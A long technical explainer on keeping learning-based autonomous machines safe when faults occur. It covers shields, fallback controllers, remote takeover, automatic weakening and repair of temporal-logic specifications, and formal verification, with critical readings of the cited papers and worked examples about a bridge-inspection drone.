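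The guarantee requires well-calibrated models and nearly Gaussian predictions, but on one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 prediction steps failed Goodall's own tests for a Gaussian distribution. The formula for the ellipsoids' size is also meant for a single variable, so in a task with four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to contain 99.99 percent of outcomes contains about 99.2 percent. An outcome outside the ellipsoid isn't necessarily a violation, so the real risk may be much lower, but an assessor should ask for a corrected bound.

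At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks. On seven tasks, it had the highest reward, counting ties, among the methods with no violations. A Lagrangian method had a safety probability of zero on four tasks. The shielded agent committed violations early in training, before its models were accurate, so a real machine would first need data from a safe source.

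On a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the invariant set was so small that the backup policy acted at every step and the learning agent never controlled the robot. The robot still stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so. The checks are also too slow for the bridge drone, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Even on a simple pole-balancing task, a check took about 0.75 seconds for five steps ahead and 6.5 seconds for 100.

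The models' uncertainty depends on how familiar a state is, but a drone with a worn motor may fly through entirely familiar states. The software would then predict healthy behaviour with high confidence, so it still needs a separate fault detector.

### The Clausthal dependability cage

A fallback can also be a person. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that lets a remote operator take over an autonomous parcel van. The on-board monitor, called a dependability cage, computes a zone ahead of the van from its speed and steering angle. If laser readings show an obstacle in this zone, or the camera image is too blurred, the monitor triggers an emergency stop.

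The van has four modes:

- In full autonomous driving, the van drives itself.
- In limited autonomous driving, it keeps a smaller distance from obstacles while the operator supervises.
- In remote manual driving, the operator steers.
- In an emergency stop, the van stands still.

The van correctly stops before the operator takes over. At 15 m/s, it would travel 30 metres if it waited two seconds for the operator to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection and less urgent decisions to people.

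Aniculaesei and colleagues first tested the system on a one-eighth-scale model car. When an obstacle narrowed the road, the car stopped, and the operator switched it to limited autonomous driving so it could squeeze past. When leaves covered the camera, the operator asked the postman to remove them.

They then drove a full-size electric vehicle towards a stationary object on a test track in Brunswick, at speeds of 5 to 20 m/s. They had to adjust the laser settings and the protected zone because of sunlight and the larger vehicle's different dynamics. They report that the system then detected the object and requested an emergency stop one metre before impact. Taken literally, this is much too late, because even at 5 m/s the vehicle would need 2.5 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². They may mean that the vehicle stopped one metre short of the object. They give no stopping distances, takeover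 times or number of trials, so the tests show that the handover can work, but not how reliably.

Aniculaesei and colleagues also ran a model checker on the logic for changing modes. They concluded that the van stays safe during a handover, but they assumed that delays from the sensors and the radio network are negligible. If a sensor reading arrives late, their conclusion may not hold even for the automatic stop.

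### Returning to full service

A system should return to a higher level only when the cause of the fault is gone. The symptom can disappear while the fault remains, because degraded operation often hides faults. A worn motor can look healthy at 1 m/s, so the drone has to pass another test stop before it speeds up. It must also be in a state that level 1 allows. In the Clausthal system, the operator checks live images to confirm that the camera is clear before restoring full autonomy.

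Without such evidence, the system can oscillate. It slows down, the reading improves, it speeds up and the fault reappears. Each change takes time and carries some risk. The simplest protection is to make the condition for returning to normal service stricter than the condition for leaving it. Jäger and colleagues' robot returns control to the agent only after its error has shrunk to well inside a region where the fallback is stable. During a recovery, it may switch fallbacks, but only to one that recovers faster, which limits the number of switches.

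A waiting time before the drone returns to level 1 helps with intermittent faults. Suppose a healthy range finder loses its reading once every 30 minutes on average, and one with a loose connector loses it every 20 seconds. If the drone must first receive 60 seconds of uninterrupted readings, the healthy sensor passes 97 percent of the time and the loose one 5 percent. A connector that fails every ten minutes would still pass 90 percent of the time, so the number of returns per flight should also be limited. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated recovery attempts for the same reason. The wait must also fit within the two minutes that the drone may spend at level 2.

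Engineers have more experience with recovery in online services than in drones, because online services degrade so often. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that manages overload in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Every two minutes, HiLO combines load reports from the services and selects one of six prepared states, from full quality to the most degraded. Before HiLO, each service degraded by its own rules. In one incident, a traffic spike of less than ten minutes made results inconsistent for more than four hours.

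HiLO moves to a more degraded state as load rises but damps its return to less degraded states by an adjustable factor. In January 2026, it handled nine traffic surges of up to 2.38 times the normal peak. Search relevance fell by at most 0.425 points, within the target of 0.5.

Damping did not prevent every oscillation. When engineers took a large data centre offline for more than 30 hours, another data centre had to absorb part of its traffic but had too few processors for one model. HiLO repeatedly degraded and restored the service, because degrading it reduced the load enough to meet the condition for restoring it. The switching continued until engineers added capacity hours later.

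Suppose full service needs 110 percent of capacity and the degraded state uses 20 percent less, or 88 percent. A rule that restores full service whenever load is below 90 percent will cause an overload every time. The rule should instead estimate the load at full service, 88/0.8 = 110 percent, and wait until the estimate is below 100 percent.

Risvik and colleagues accepted the oscillation because staying degraded for too long would have cost Bing more revenue. For a drone or vehicle, returning to full service too early can cause a crash, so longer damping is usually worth the lost performance. A capacity shortage once degraded Bing's service every day for over two weeks, but the problem looked minor because search quality stayed within its limits. Fleet operators could miss a similar problem. Risvik and colleagues now track how often, how deeply and for how long the service degrades.

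### When the fallback depends on the failed part

A remote driver can't help if the radio link is broken. In the Clausthal system, the van can still stop without the link because the monitor is on board. But only the operator can release it from an emergency stop, so it would stay where it stopped until the link returned. If a lost server connection was the cause in Wuhan, the system there had the same weakness. One operator may also have to help many vans at once, as in the San Francisco power failure.

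Less obvious dependencies, such as a shared sensor, matter just as much. If the agent, the monitor and the fallback all use the same range finder and its reading sticks at five metres, the monitor will not trigger a switch, and the fallback could not avoid the girder anyway. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the risk of such shared faults.

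Shared faults can cause most of the failures that disable both the agent and its fallback. Suppose the agent's equipment fails once per 1,000 hours, and the fallback is unavailable one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together once per million hours. If 5 percent of the agent's failures also disable the fallback, both occur together once per 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

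The engineer can look for shared parts by listing everything each fallback needs, including power and computing. For the bridge drone, the list might begin like this:

| Fallback | What it needs besides motors and power | Example of a fault that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Radio link, camera, available pilot | Lost link |
| Flight to the landing site | A working range finder, position, 100 seconds of energy | Fog that blinds both range finders |
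| Vertical descent | Barometer, gyroscopes, clear ground below | People under the bridge |

For each fault, at least one fallback in the table must remain usable, and the monitor that triggers it must still work. All three fallbacks need motors, so this drone has none left if a fault stops the motors.

HiLO offers a useful rule for a fallback that depends on a central controller. Each service calculates its own degradation level and applies either that level or HiLO's, whichever is more restrictive. If HiLO fails, the services continue with their own levels. A vehicle could follow the same rule by letting a remote operator make it more cautious at any time, but less cautious only if its own checks pass.

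The condition for safe degradation also applies to the link. As long as the link can fail, the van must enter only states from which it can act safely without outside help. Before it drives onto a 600-metre overpass with nowhere to stop, it must therefore be able to drive off the other end without the link.

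## Weaken the requirements when no prepared service level can be met

Prepared service levels and fallbacks cover only the faults that engineers anticipated. The bridge drone, for example, has no valid service level if fog blinds both range finders and the camera at once. Its software can then abandon the requirements or look for weaker ones that the drone can still meet. Researchers have built programs that search for weaker requirements automatically, which raises the question of who decides whether a weaker requirement is acceptable.

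### What a guarantee is worth after an assumption fails

Most synthesized controllers satisfy a specification of the form

assumptions → guarantees.

A specification that says "if the assumptions hold, the system works correctly" is true whenever an assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that any behaviour then satisfies it. In the paper's example, a flight-control system must work correctly only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still count as correct. The shield by Alshiekh and colleagues has the same gap, because it stops blocking actions once the drone's behaviour contradicts its model.

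A controller can also satisfy the specification by making an assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player instead of winning.

The simplest remedy is to synthesize a controller that works without the assumption. This is rarely possible, because engineers usually add an assumption only when no controller can keep the guarantees without it. When no such controller exists, engineers have to weaken some of the guarantees.

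### Find the smallest weakening

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement and recovery as strengthening it again. It expresses requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to ordinary temporal logic. The symbol □[0,60] means "at every moment in the next 60 seconds", and ◇[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds". The drone's three-metre margin for the next minute is written as □[0,60](distance > 3).

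Each formula has a robustness score, which measures how far the system is from violating it. A negative score indicates a violation. For "distance > 3", the score is the distance minus 3. For □, it is the lowest score in the interval, and for ◇, the highest. So □(distance > 3) scores 0.4 if the drone's closest distance in the interval is 3.4 metres, and −0.5 if it is 2.5 metres.

To let a requirement change, the engineer replaces a fixed number with a parameter and sets its range:

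- The optimal requirement is the strictest version worth having.
- The minimal requirement is the weakest version that the stakeholders accept.
- The current requirement is the version the system is trying to meet now, somewhere between the other two.

Chu and colleagues use the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed:

| Requirement | Optimal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
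| When visibility falls below 20 metres, get within 10 metres of the pipeline | Within 5 seconds | Within 15 seconds |
| Keep up enough thrust to finish on time | More than 100 newtons | More than 50 newtons |

When a detector reports a fault, an optimizer searches for a new requirement within the approved range and a sequence of actions that meets it, using a model to predict the vehicle's motion. It picks the combination that weakens the old requirement least, measured by the difference between the robustness scores of the new and old requirements.

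For example, if thrust falls to 80 newtons, the 100-newton requirement scores −20. Weakening the requirement by 30 newtons, to 70, would raise the score to 10. The optimizer would instead weaken it by about 20 newtons, to just under 80.

The optimizer relaxes time limits in the same way. Suppose the vehicle is 28 metres from the pipeline when the water turns murky, and it has five seconds to get within 10 metres. Diving at 4 metres per second, it would take 4.5 seconds. If a thruster failure halves its speed, it needs nine seconds, so the optimizer relaxes the limit to about nine and orders a full-speed dive. From 45 metres away, the dive would take 17.5 seconds at half speed, and no permitted requirement would work.

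The smallest weakening leaves almost no margin. A slight current could make the vehicle miss the nine-second limit too, and Chu and colleagues' model doesn't include currents. The software replans as the vehicle moves, which corrects some of the error. An engineer could also require the predicted motion to have a robustness score well above zero.

Chu and colleagues ran 100 randomly generated simulations to compare their method with TOMASys, a framework that picks from responses fixed at design time. Their main measure was the robustness score of the minimal requirement, added up over each period of degradation and recovery. Their method's total was about twice that of TOMASys for visibility and 24.3 higher for thrust. The vehicle inspected an average of 86 metres of pipeline with their method and 50 metres with TOMASys, but results varied more between runs with their method. Because the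 main measure is a total, high scores at some moments can hide violations of the minimal requirement at others.

The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, and a cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. Chu and colleagues noticed no delays, but even the average search would be too slow for the bridge drone. In just under 2 percent of cycles, the optimizer found no solution.

Chu and colleagues say that the method does not suit hard safety requirements such as collision avoidance. On the bridge drone, it could relax the requirements for the number of photographs or the inspection time while a shield still enforces the required distance from the girders.

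The optimizer checks a requirement against one predicted future. In *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, Andrew and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that checks time limits against every behaviour in a model. Their example is a lift that must arrive within 30 seconds but, with a worn motor, can only guarantee 60. A model checker looks for behaviour that breaks the time limit, and the algorithm uses each counterexample to relax the limit. They prove that the algorithm finds the strictest limit that holds for every behaviour in the model, or establishes that none exists. An engineer could use it before deployment to set the time limits for a degraded service level.

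### Repair the rules and recompute the shield

A rule such as "never run the pump in methane" has no numerical threshold to relax. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents RepairRL, which changes the logic of the rules instead.

It uses specifications in a restricted form of temporal logic known as GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". The assumptions and the guarantees can each contain:

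- initial conditions
- step rules, written G(…), which limit what may happen from one step to the next
- recurring goals, written GF(…), which must come true again and again without end.

With these restrictions, synthesis takes polynomial time in the size of the game. RepairRL's shield enforces the step rules but only ensures that the recurring goals remain achievable.

The main example is a pump that removes water from a mine. Running it in methane could cause an explosion.

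| | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | After high water, the pump is on | G(high water → X pump) |
| Guarantee 2 | After methane, the pump is off | G(methane → X ¬pump) |
| Assumption 1 | Two steps of pumping end high water | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬high water) |
| Assumption 2 | High water and methane never coincide | G(¬high water ∨ ¬methane) |

Here Y means "at the previous step". If high water and methane do coincide, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. RepairRL responds as follows:

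1. A checker detects that the readings violate assumption 2, and the software pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In this case it can simply remove assumption 2.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the specification is still realizable, meaning that some controller can keep the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. Here it is not, so the program produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the surroundings to force a violation.
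4. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that the counter-strategy no longer causes a violation. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the specification is realizable.
5. The synthesis program computes a new shield, and the agent resumes.

The repair changes guarantee 1 to G((high water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump), so the pump stays off when methane is present, even if the water is high.

The repaired rules do not limit how far the water can rise. In the simulation, methane lasts four steps on average. At the highest inflow, four steps are enough to raise the water from the alarm level of 10 units to the maximum of 18.

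Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a goal that high water must always clear eventually. No controller can meet this goal if the methane never goes away, so they had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for two consecutive steps. No observation can disprove this assumption, so the checker can only issue a warning when the wait becomes unusually long.

### What the soundness theorem covers

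The theorem applies if the original specification was realizable and the observed events violated its assumptions. The repaired specification then has these properties:

- The observed events satisfy the new assumptions.
- The new specification is realizable.
- The new assumptions allow everything that the old ones allowed.
- The new guarantees allow everything that the old ones allowed.

A specification with no guarantees would meet these conditions. RepairRL tries milder repairs first, but it can end up with such a specification if they all fail.

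Georgescu and colleagues also conclude that the system's current state lies in the new safe set, so that the shield always has an action available, but this does not follow from the theorem. If a specification is realizable, some controller can satisfy it from the starting conditions, but the system may by now be in a state from which no controller can satisfy it under the new assumptions.

Their second test, the video game *Seaquest*, illustrates the problem. A submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step and can rise four units of depth per step. Surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 therefore takes 23 steps, and 30 units of oxygen are enough. If consumption doubles when the submarine is at that depth with 30 units left, it needs 46 units to surface, and no repair can save it.

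The test could not expose this failure because consumption always doubled when 48 of the 64 units remained. According to the specification's figures, the submarine could be no deeper than 64 at that point, and it needs only 32 units to surface from there. On a real machine, the software should check that the current state is in the new safe set before it resumes operation.

### How well RepairRL worked

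The agents trained under normal conditions, and the researchers then tested them in conditions that violated an assumption:

| Method | Mine pump: reward | Mine pump: success | *Seaquest*: reward | *Seaquest*: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| RepairRL | −765 | 100% | 58.8 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimization | −780 | 1% | 20.0 | 100% |
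| Lagrangian method | −691 | 1% | 22.5 | 100% |

The original shields had worked perfectly in training, so the failed assumption alone made them useless. The two methods that limit expected cost also satisfied the mine pump's rules in training but violated them in nearly every test. In *Seaquest*, these methods kept the submarine safe but earned little reward.

For the mine pump, success means keeping the repaired rules, so a run could count as a success even if the water rose to its maximum. In *Seaquest*, success means never running out of oxygen. To keep that rule, RepairRL dropped the goals of reaching the two deepest groups of divers.

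The *Seaquest* test is also easier than it looks, because the specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen use, along with the faster rate. The repair only had to remove the assumption that faster use would not begin at that oxygen level. An agent whose shield had been repaired in advance earned 75.6, a difference within the margin of error. For a fault that engineers can foresee this clearly, a prepared service level works as well and avoids the pause. A jammed rudder would be a harder test, because the specification has no variable for it.

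### Choose among the possible repairs

There are usually several ways to repair a specification, and the first one found may give up too much. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, illustrate this with an arbiter, a component that decides which of two devices may use a shared data bus. It has four guarantees:

- If the first device requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
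- If the second device requests the bus, it eventually gets access.
- Neither device has access while the bus is inactive.
- The two devices never have access at the same time.

The original specification assumes that the bus is always active, but this assumption fails when somebody locks the bus. An earlier repair method, on which RepairRL builds, removed both the assumption and the third guarantee, so the arbiter could grant access to an inactive bus.

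A better repair assumes only that the bus is active infinitely often, written GF(active). The arbiter can then wait until the bus is active and serve the devices in turn, which keeps all four guarantees. The earlier method could not find this repair because it never weakened "always" to "infinitely often".

The new assumption puts no limit on the wait. That may be acceptable for a queue of data, but for a drone waiting for permission to land, the assumption would need a deadline, such as "the link returns within 30 seconds".

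Georgescu and colleagues propose three rules for comparing repairs:

- If two repairs make the same assumptions, choose the one with the stronger guarantees.
- If they have the same guarantees, choose the one with the stronger assumptions.
- If each keeps a guarantee that the other gives up, logic cannot rank them, and a person who knows the system has to choose.

The mine pump is an example of the third rule. Its two guarantees are written in symbols as "after a, do c" and "after b, do not do c", and the formulas don't show that b stands for an explosive gas.

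The second rule is more debatable. Engineers usually prefer weak assumptions because a controller that needs less from its surroundings works in more situations. Georgescu and colleagues object that a single observation is little evidence for a broad new assumption. If the first choice is poor, the software may have to weaken it again after the next unexpected observation and lose a guarantee that a different first choice would have kept. But the software could avoid this by repairing the original specification for both observations together.

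Preferring strong assumptions can also leave a system unprotected more often. The final repair of the arbiter includes a second assumption, that the bus is inactive only while neither device is requesting or using it. This assumption fits the one observation, but it fails the first time somebody locks the bus during a request, and the arbiter then has no guarantee until the next repair.

The new algorithm can add a condition to a rule, add an alternative way to satisfy it, or turn an immediate duty into an eventual one. Georgescu and colleagues compared it with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and as few guarantees as possible:

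| Case study | Guarantees deleted by the baseline | Guarantees weakened by the new algorithm, as reported | Realizable repairs explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | 1 | None | 546 |
| Lift | None | None | 21 |
| Traffic light, one car | 1 | None | 3 |
| Traffic lights, two cars | None | None | 21 |
| Mine pump | 1 | None | 3,762 |

The new algorithm's repair ranked higher in all five cases. In the lift and two-car cases, its only advantage was that it kept stronger assumptions.

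### A repair that passes for the wrong reason

The mine pump result in that table is wrong. The repaired specification in the paper's appendix does weaken the methane rule. If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step unless methane and high water are both present at that next step. The specification also adds the assumption that methane and high water never coincide while the pump is running.

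Suppose both alarms come on just before the controller sets the pump. If the controller leaves the pump off and one alarm then clears, the high-water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step, while the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller can avoid this conflict only by switching the pump on immediately, despite the methane. That breaks the new assumption, after which the specification requires nothing more. The repair is therefore realizable only because the controller can take the most dangerous action available.

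*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a well-separation check for this kind of error. The check ignores the guarantees and tests whether the controller could force an assumption to fail. The controller in the repaired mine pump could, so the check would flag that specification. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) prevents a related error during synthesis by requiring the controller always to leave the surroundings a way to meet their recurring assumptions. The mine pump's assumption is a step rule, not a recurring assumption, so the well-separation check is the one to use here. Automatic repair software should run this check on every repaired specification.

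### Who may weaken a requirement

The method by Chu and colleagues keeps the optimizer within a range that stakeholders approve in advance. RepairRL rewrites the rules without anyone's approval and records each change in readable form. The record helps investigators afterwards, but it does not prevent a bad repair.

Asking a person during operation is often too slow. The drone's operator can't compare formulas while the drone drifts towards a girder. The people responsible for safety should therefore decide before deployment which requirements the software may weaken and by how much. If a fault requires any other change, the system should switch to a fallback and wait for a person to approve the change.

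Georgescu and colleagues doubt that stakeholders can rank all the guarantees of a large industrial system. Stakeholders may not need a full ranking, because they can much more easily pick out the few requirements that protect people's lives and forbid any repair from weakening them. For the mine pump, protecting the methane rule in this way would have ruled out the dangerous repair.

A minimum safety requirement is useful only if the machine can meet it. The bridge drone cannot guarantee a three-metre distance after losing every distance sensor, so keeping that distance cannot be the minimum requirement for all faults. "Never come down where people may be" is a better choice. Even a drone that can only descend vertically can meet this requirement if the operator keeps the ground below the flight clear and the wind doesn't carry the drone outside the cleared area.

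The system should also restore a weakened requirement when conditions improve. Chu and colleagues do this, but RepairRL only weakens requirements. Its submarine would not regain the goal of reaching the deepest divers even if oxygen use returned to normal.

### What protects the system during the repair

RepairRL pauses the agent until the new shield is ready. This is harmless in a video game, but in a real mine the water keeps rising during the pause, and a drone in flight cannot pause.

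During the repair, the fallback controller has to act without relying on the assumption that failed. The condition for safe degradation still applies, but the switching time now includes the whole repair. For the bridge drone, a repair that takes longer than the two minutes allowed at level 2 is too slow to use in flight. If the software misses that deadline, the fallback controller should stay in control and land the drone.

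The methods are probably too slow for most machines. Georgescu and colleagues say their search takes too long to run during operation, so they suggest predicting likely failures and computing the repairs in advance. Each repair then becomes another prepared service level, which people can review, verify and test before the machine needs it.

Brief violations of an assumption may not need a repair. Bloem and colleagues describe controllers that keep their guarantees through up to k violations, as long as the system then gets a violation-free period long enough to recover. A drone with such a controller could miss a few readings in a row and keep its guarantees without changing any rule. The engineer has to choose k before deployment, and some assumptions are so important that no controller can tolerate even one violation of them.

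## Verify the restriction and the software that enforces it

Whether a service level comes from a designer or from an automatic repair, an engineer has to verify it before a machine relies on it. Four separate claims need checking:

- The specification is realizable at every service level, so a permitted action always exists.
- The shield or filter lets through only actions that keep the specification.
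- The learned policy still behaves acceptably when the shield restricts it.
- The running code finishes each decision before its deadline.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. For example, a correct shield is no use if its answer arrives too late.

### Does a permitted action always exist?

Suppose the bridge drone flies along a channel 15 metres wide between two girders. Level 1 requires 7 metres to each girder, which leaves a corridor one metre wide. Level 2 requires 8 metres to each, so no position in the channel satisfies it. The table of levels gives the drone ten seconds at 1 m/s to reach the required distance, so a drone more than 10 metres from the end of the channel cannot comply. The error would show up only when a range finder fails. An engineer therefore has to check each level separately, starting from every state in which the drone may enter it.

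For discrete states, solving the safety game determines whether the shield always has a permitted action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends this check to continuous states. The software takes as input the rules, the robot's equations of motion and the possible ranges of its sensor readings. It treats the readings and the shield's memory as an opponent's moves and checks whether a permitted action exists for every combination of them.

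Rules that refer back to earlier values can make this check run forever. Kim and colleagues avoid this by writing such rules in terms of the next values. For example, they replace "the position is the previous position plus the last step" with "if position plus step lies in region r, the next position lies in r". This works only if the current state and action fully determine the next values that the rules mention, so it can't handle random gusts.

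They tested the method on a simulated indoor robot with 23 laser distance readings. The shield prevents collisions. It also forbids the robot to repeat an action it recently tried in the same place, so that it doesn't get stuck. Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps the shield remembers and the number of cells into which it divides the possible actions. They then counted the trials, out of 500, in which the shield found no permitted action:

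| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered steps and 30 cells, the shield never failed in testing, but the check showed that the specification was unrealizable. This may be because 100 steps can rule out all 30 cells in one place, whereas 13 steps can rule out at most 13. Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem, because 500 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6 percent.

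For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues chose a realizable configuration, apparently 13 steps and 30 cells, though the paper prints the two numbers in the opposite order. Fully trained agents collided in 3 percent of runs without the shield and in none with it. An agent that received no laser data collided in 78 percent of runs without the shield and in 1 percent with it. Kim and colleagues attribute the collisions that happened with the shield to obstacles that the 23 laser beams missed. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 27 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so a narrow obstacle can stand between them.

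The collision rules cover only the robot's next step. This is enough because the robot moves in separate steps and has no momentum, but rules for a vehicle must account for its braking distance.

### Does the shield enforce the specification?

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as a train whose computer decides once a second whether to brake. To prove such a system safe, an engineer writes the controller, the equations of motion and the safety condition in differential dynamic logic, and supplies an invariant. A theorem prover checks that the invariant holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after one cycle of decision and motion. By induction, it holds after any number of cycles. This kind of proof covers the motion, whereas the PVS proof for the unmanned aircraft covered the order and timing of software configurations.

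Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with a train at position x that must stop before position e. Its speed is v, it can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it decides at least every T seconds. The invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train could still stop in time if it braked now. Braking preserves this. The train may accelerate only if

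x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

At 20 m/s, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T one second, the train needs 241 metres of free track before it may accelerate. A program can automatically turn this test into the shield's run-time check, so the proof and the check use the same condition. The agent's neural network can be any size, because the proof doesn't involve it. Finding an invariant is the hard part, and it takes a person who understands the machine.

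A cautious value for B makes the train run slowly. Feng and colleagues therefore leave some quantities unknown and prove the shield safe for any bounds that contain the true values. In one model, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. As the train measures its acceleration, the software tightens the bounds on θ and φ. If the first bounds guarantee braking of only 0.5 m/s², the train must allow 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. That distance falls to 235 metres if measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.85 m/s².

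Because measurements are noisy, every new bound has a small chance of being wrong, and the software subtracts that chance from a safety budget. If each reading has a standard error of 0.1 m/s² and the permitted chance of error is one in 100 million, the software must add a margin of 0.56 m/s² to a single reading, but only 0.11 m/s² to an average of 25 readings. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how many readings to average. It never sees the readings, because otherwise it could keep the favourable ones and discard the rest.

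The next table compares this adaptive shield with a fixed one that never updates its bounds. Neither had any crashes.

| Simulated task | Training crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with the adaptive shield | Reward with the fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
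| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The robot had to find the bridge before it could cross the river. With the fixed shield, it could never use what its lamp revealed, so it never learned to cross. On every task except the first, the permitted probability of a violation was one in ten million per episode. The experiments are far too short to confirm that figure, so the evidence for it comes from the proof.

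The adaptive shield handles changing terrain better than failing equipment. Its bounds on constants such as θ can only tighten, and the proof assumes that the constants stay the same. If the brakes wear after the shield has settled on a bound of 0.85 m/s², it will keep using a false bound. Resetting the bound to 0.5 m/s² may come too late, because a train travelling at 20 m/s with 300 metres left can stop in time if it brakes at 0.85 m/s² but not at 0.5 m/s². For track slope, which varies with position, Feng and colleagues loosen the estimate as the train moves away from where it measured the slope. An engineer could probably loosen a bound on brake strength over time in the same way, given a reliable limit on how fast brakes wear.

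### Reachable sets and action projection

Reachability analysis can check a finite run without an invariant. Its inputs are the possible starting states, the actions, the equations of motion and bounds on disturbances. At each step, the analysis computes a set containing every state the machine could reach and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states.

Many tools represent these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and several vectors g₁, …, gₙ, called generators:

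Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + βₙgₙ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1}.

If the next state is Ax + Bu + w, for state x, action u and disturbance w, the software multiplies the centre and generators by the matrix A. It then shifts the set by Bu and adds generators for the disturbance. For example, if the drone is 8 ± 0.1 metres from a girder and approaches at 1 ± 0.2 m/s, it is 7 ± 0.3 metres away after a second. The zonotope also records that the drone is closer if it was flying faster, which separate ranges for distance and speed would not.

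A drone's equations of motion are nonlinear, so *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight, linearizes them. The result applies to the original equations only if the bound on w also covers the linearization error, which usually grows as the drone manoeuvres harder.

The same calculation can correct an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a filter that picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps every possible next state inside a safe set. Suppose the drone is 8 metres from a girder, must stay at least 7 metres away, and proposes to approach at 1 m/s for one second. If wind could move it by up to 0.35 metres and control errors by up to 0.15 metres, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s. As with a shield, the safe set must also account for later steps.

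Finding the full set of safe actions can require a lot of computation. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) approximates the set with a zonotope that fits inside it. The zonotope never includes an unsafe action but can exclude some safe ones.

### Does the policy behave acceptably inside the shield?

A shield can enforce every rule and still prevent the machine from completing its task. With only the collision rules in force, Kim and colleagues' agent without laser data never collided, but it reached its destination in just 40 percent of runs. In many of the others, it moved back and forth until time ran out.

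Probabilistic model checking measures such behaviour over a whole mission. The inputs are an MDP, a policy and a property such as "the drone hits a girder within 10,000 steps". As Heck and colleagues explain, a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, because it settles which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

The sum runs over the actions a. The policy π must include the shield's corrections, or the result will describe an agent that never flies. The model checker then calculates the probability of the property. For the drone that hovers near a girder, with gusts in 1 percent of steps, the results for a whole flight are:

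| Hovering distance | Probability of hitting the girder |
|---|---|
| 3 cells | 63% |
| 4 cells | 1% |
| 5 cells | 0.01% |

Only the five-cell policy meets a mission limit of 0.001.

The method needs a finite list of states, so an engineer has to divide continuous positions and speeds into cells, but the policy may choose different actions at different points in the same cell. Complicated properties also enlarge the model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that combining an MDP with a temporal-logic formula can make the model exponentially larger.

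An early study shows that verification results depend heavily on which property is checked and which states are modelled. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) checked agents that faced a moving adversary on a grid of 36 cells. One agent learned to avoid almost all collisions, but the model checker calculated a zero probability that it would reach its goal. The best agent had a 10 percent chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps. The Markov chain did not include the adversary's position, so it could not be used to measure collision risk directly.

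### Checking the neural network itself

Neural-network verification works directly on continuous inputs. An engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as all readings within 10 centimetres of a given value, and a set of unsafe outputs. The verification software determines whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output.

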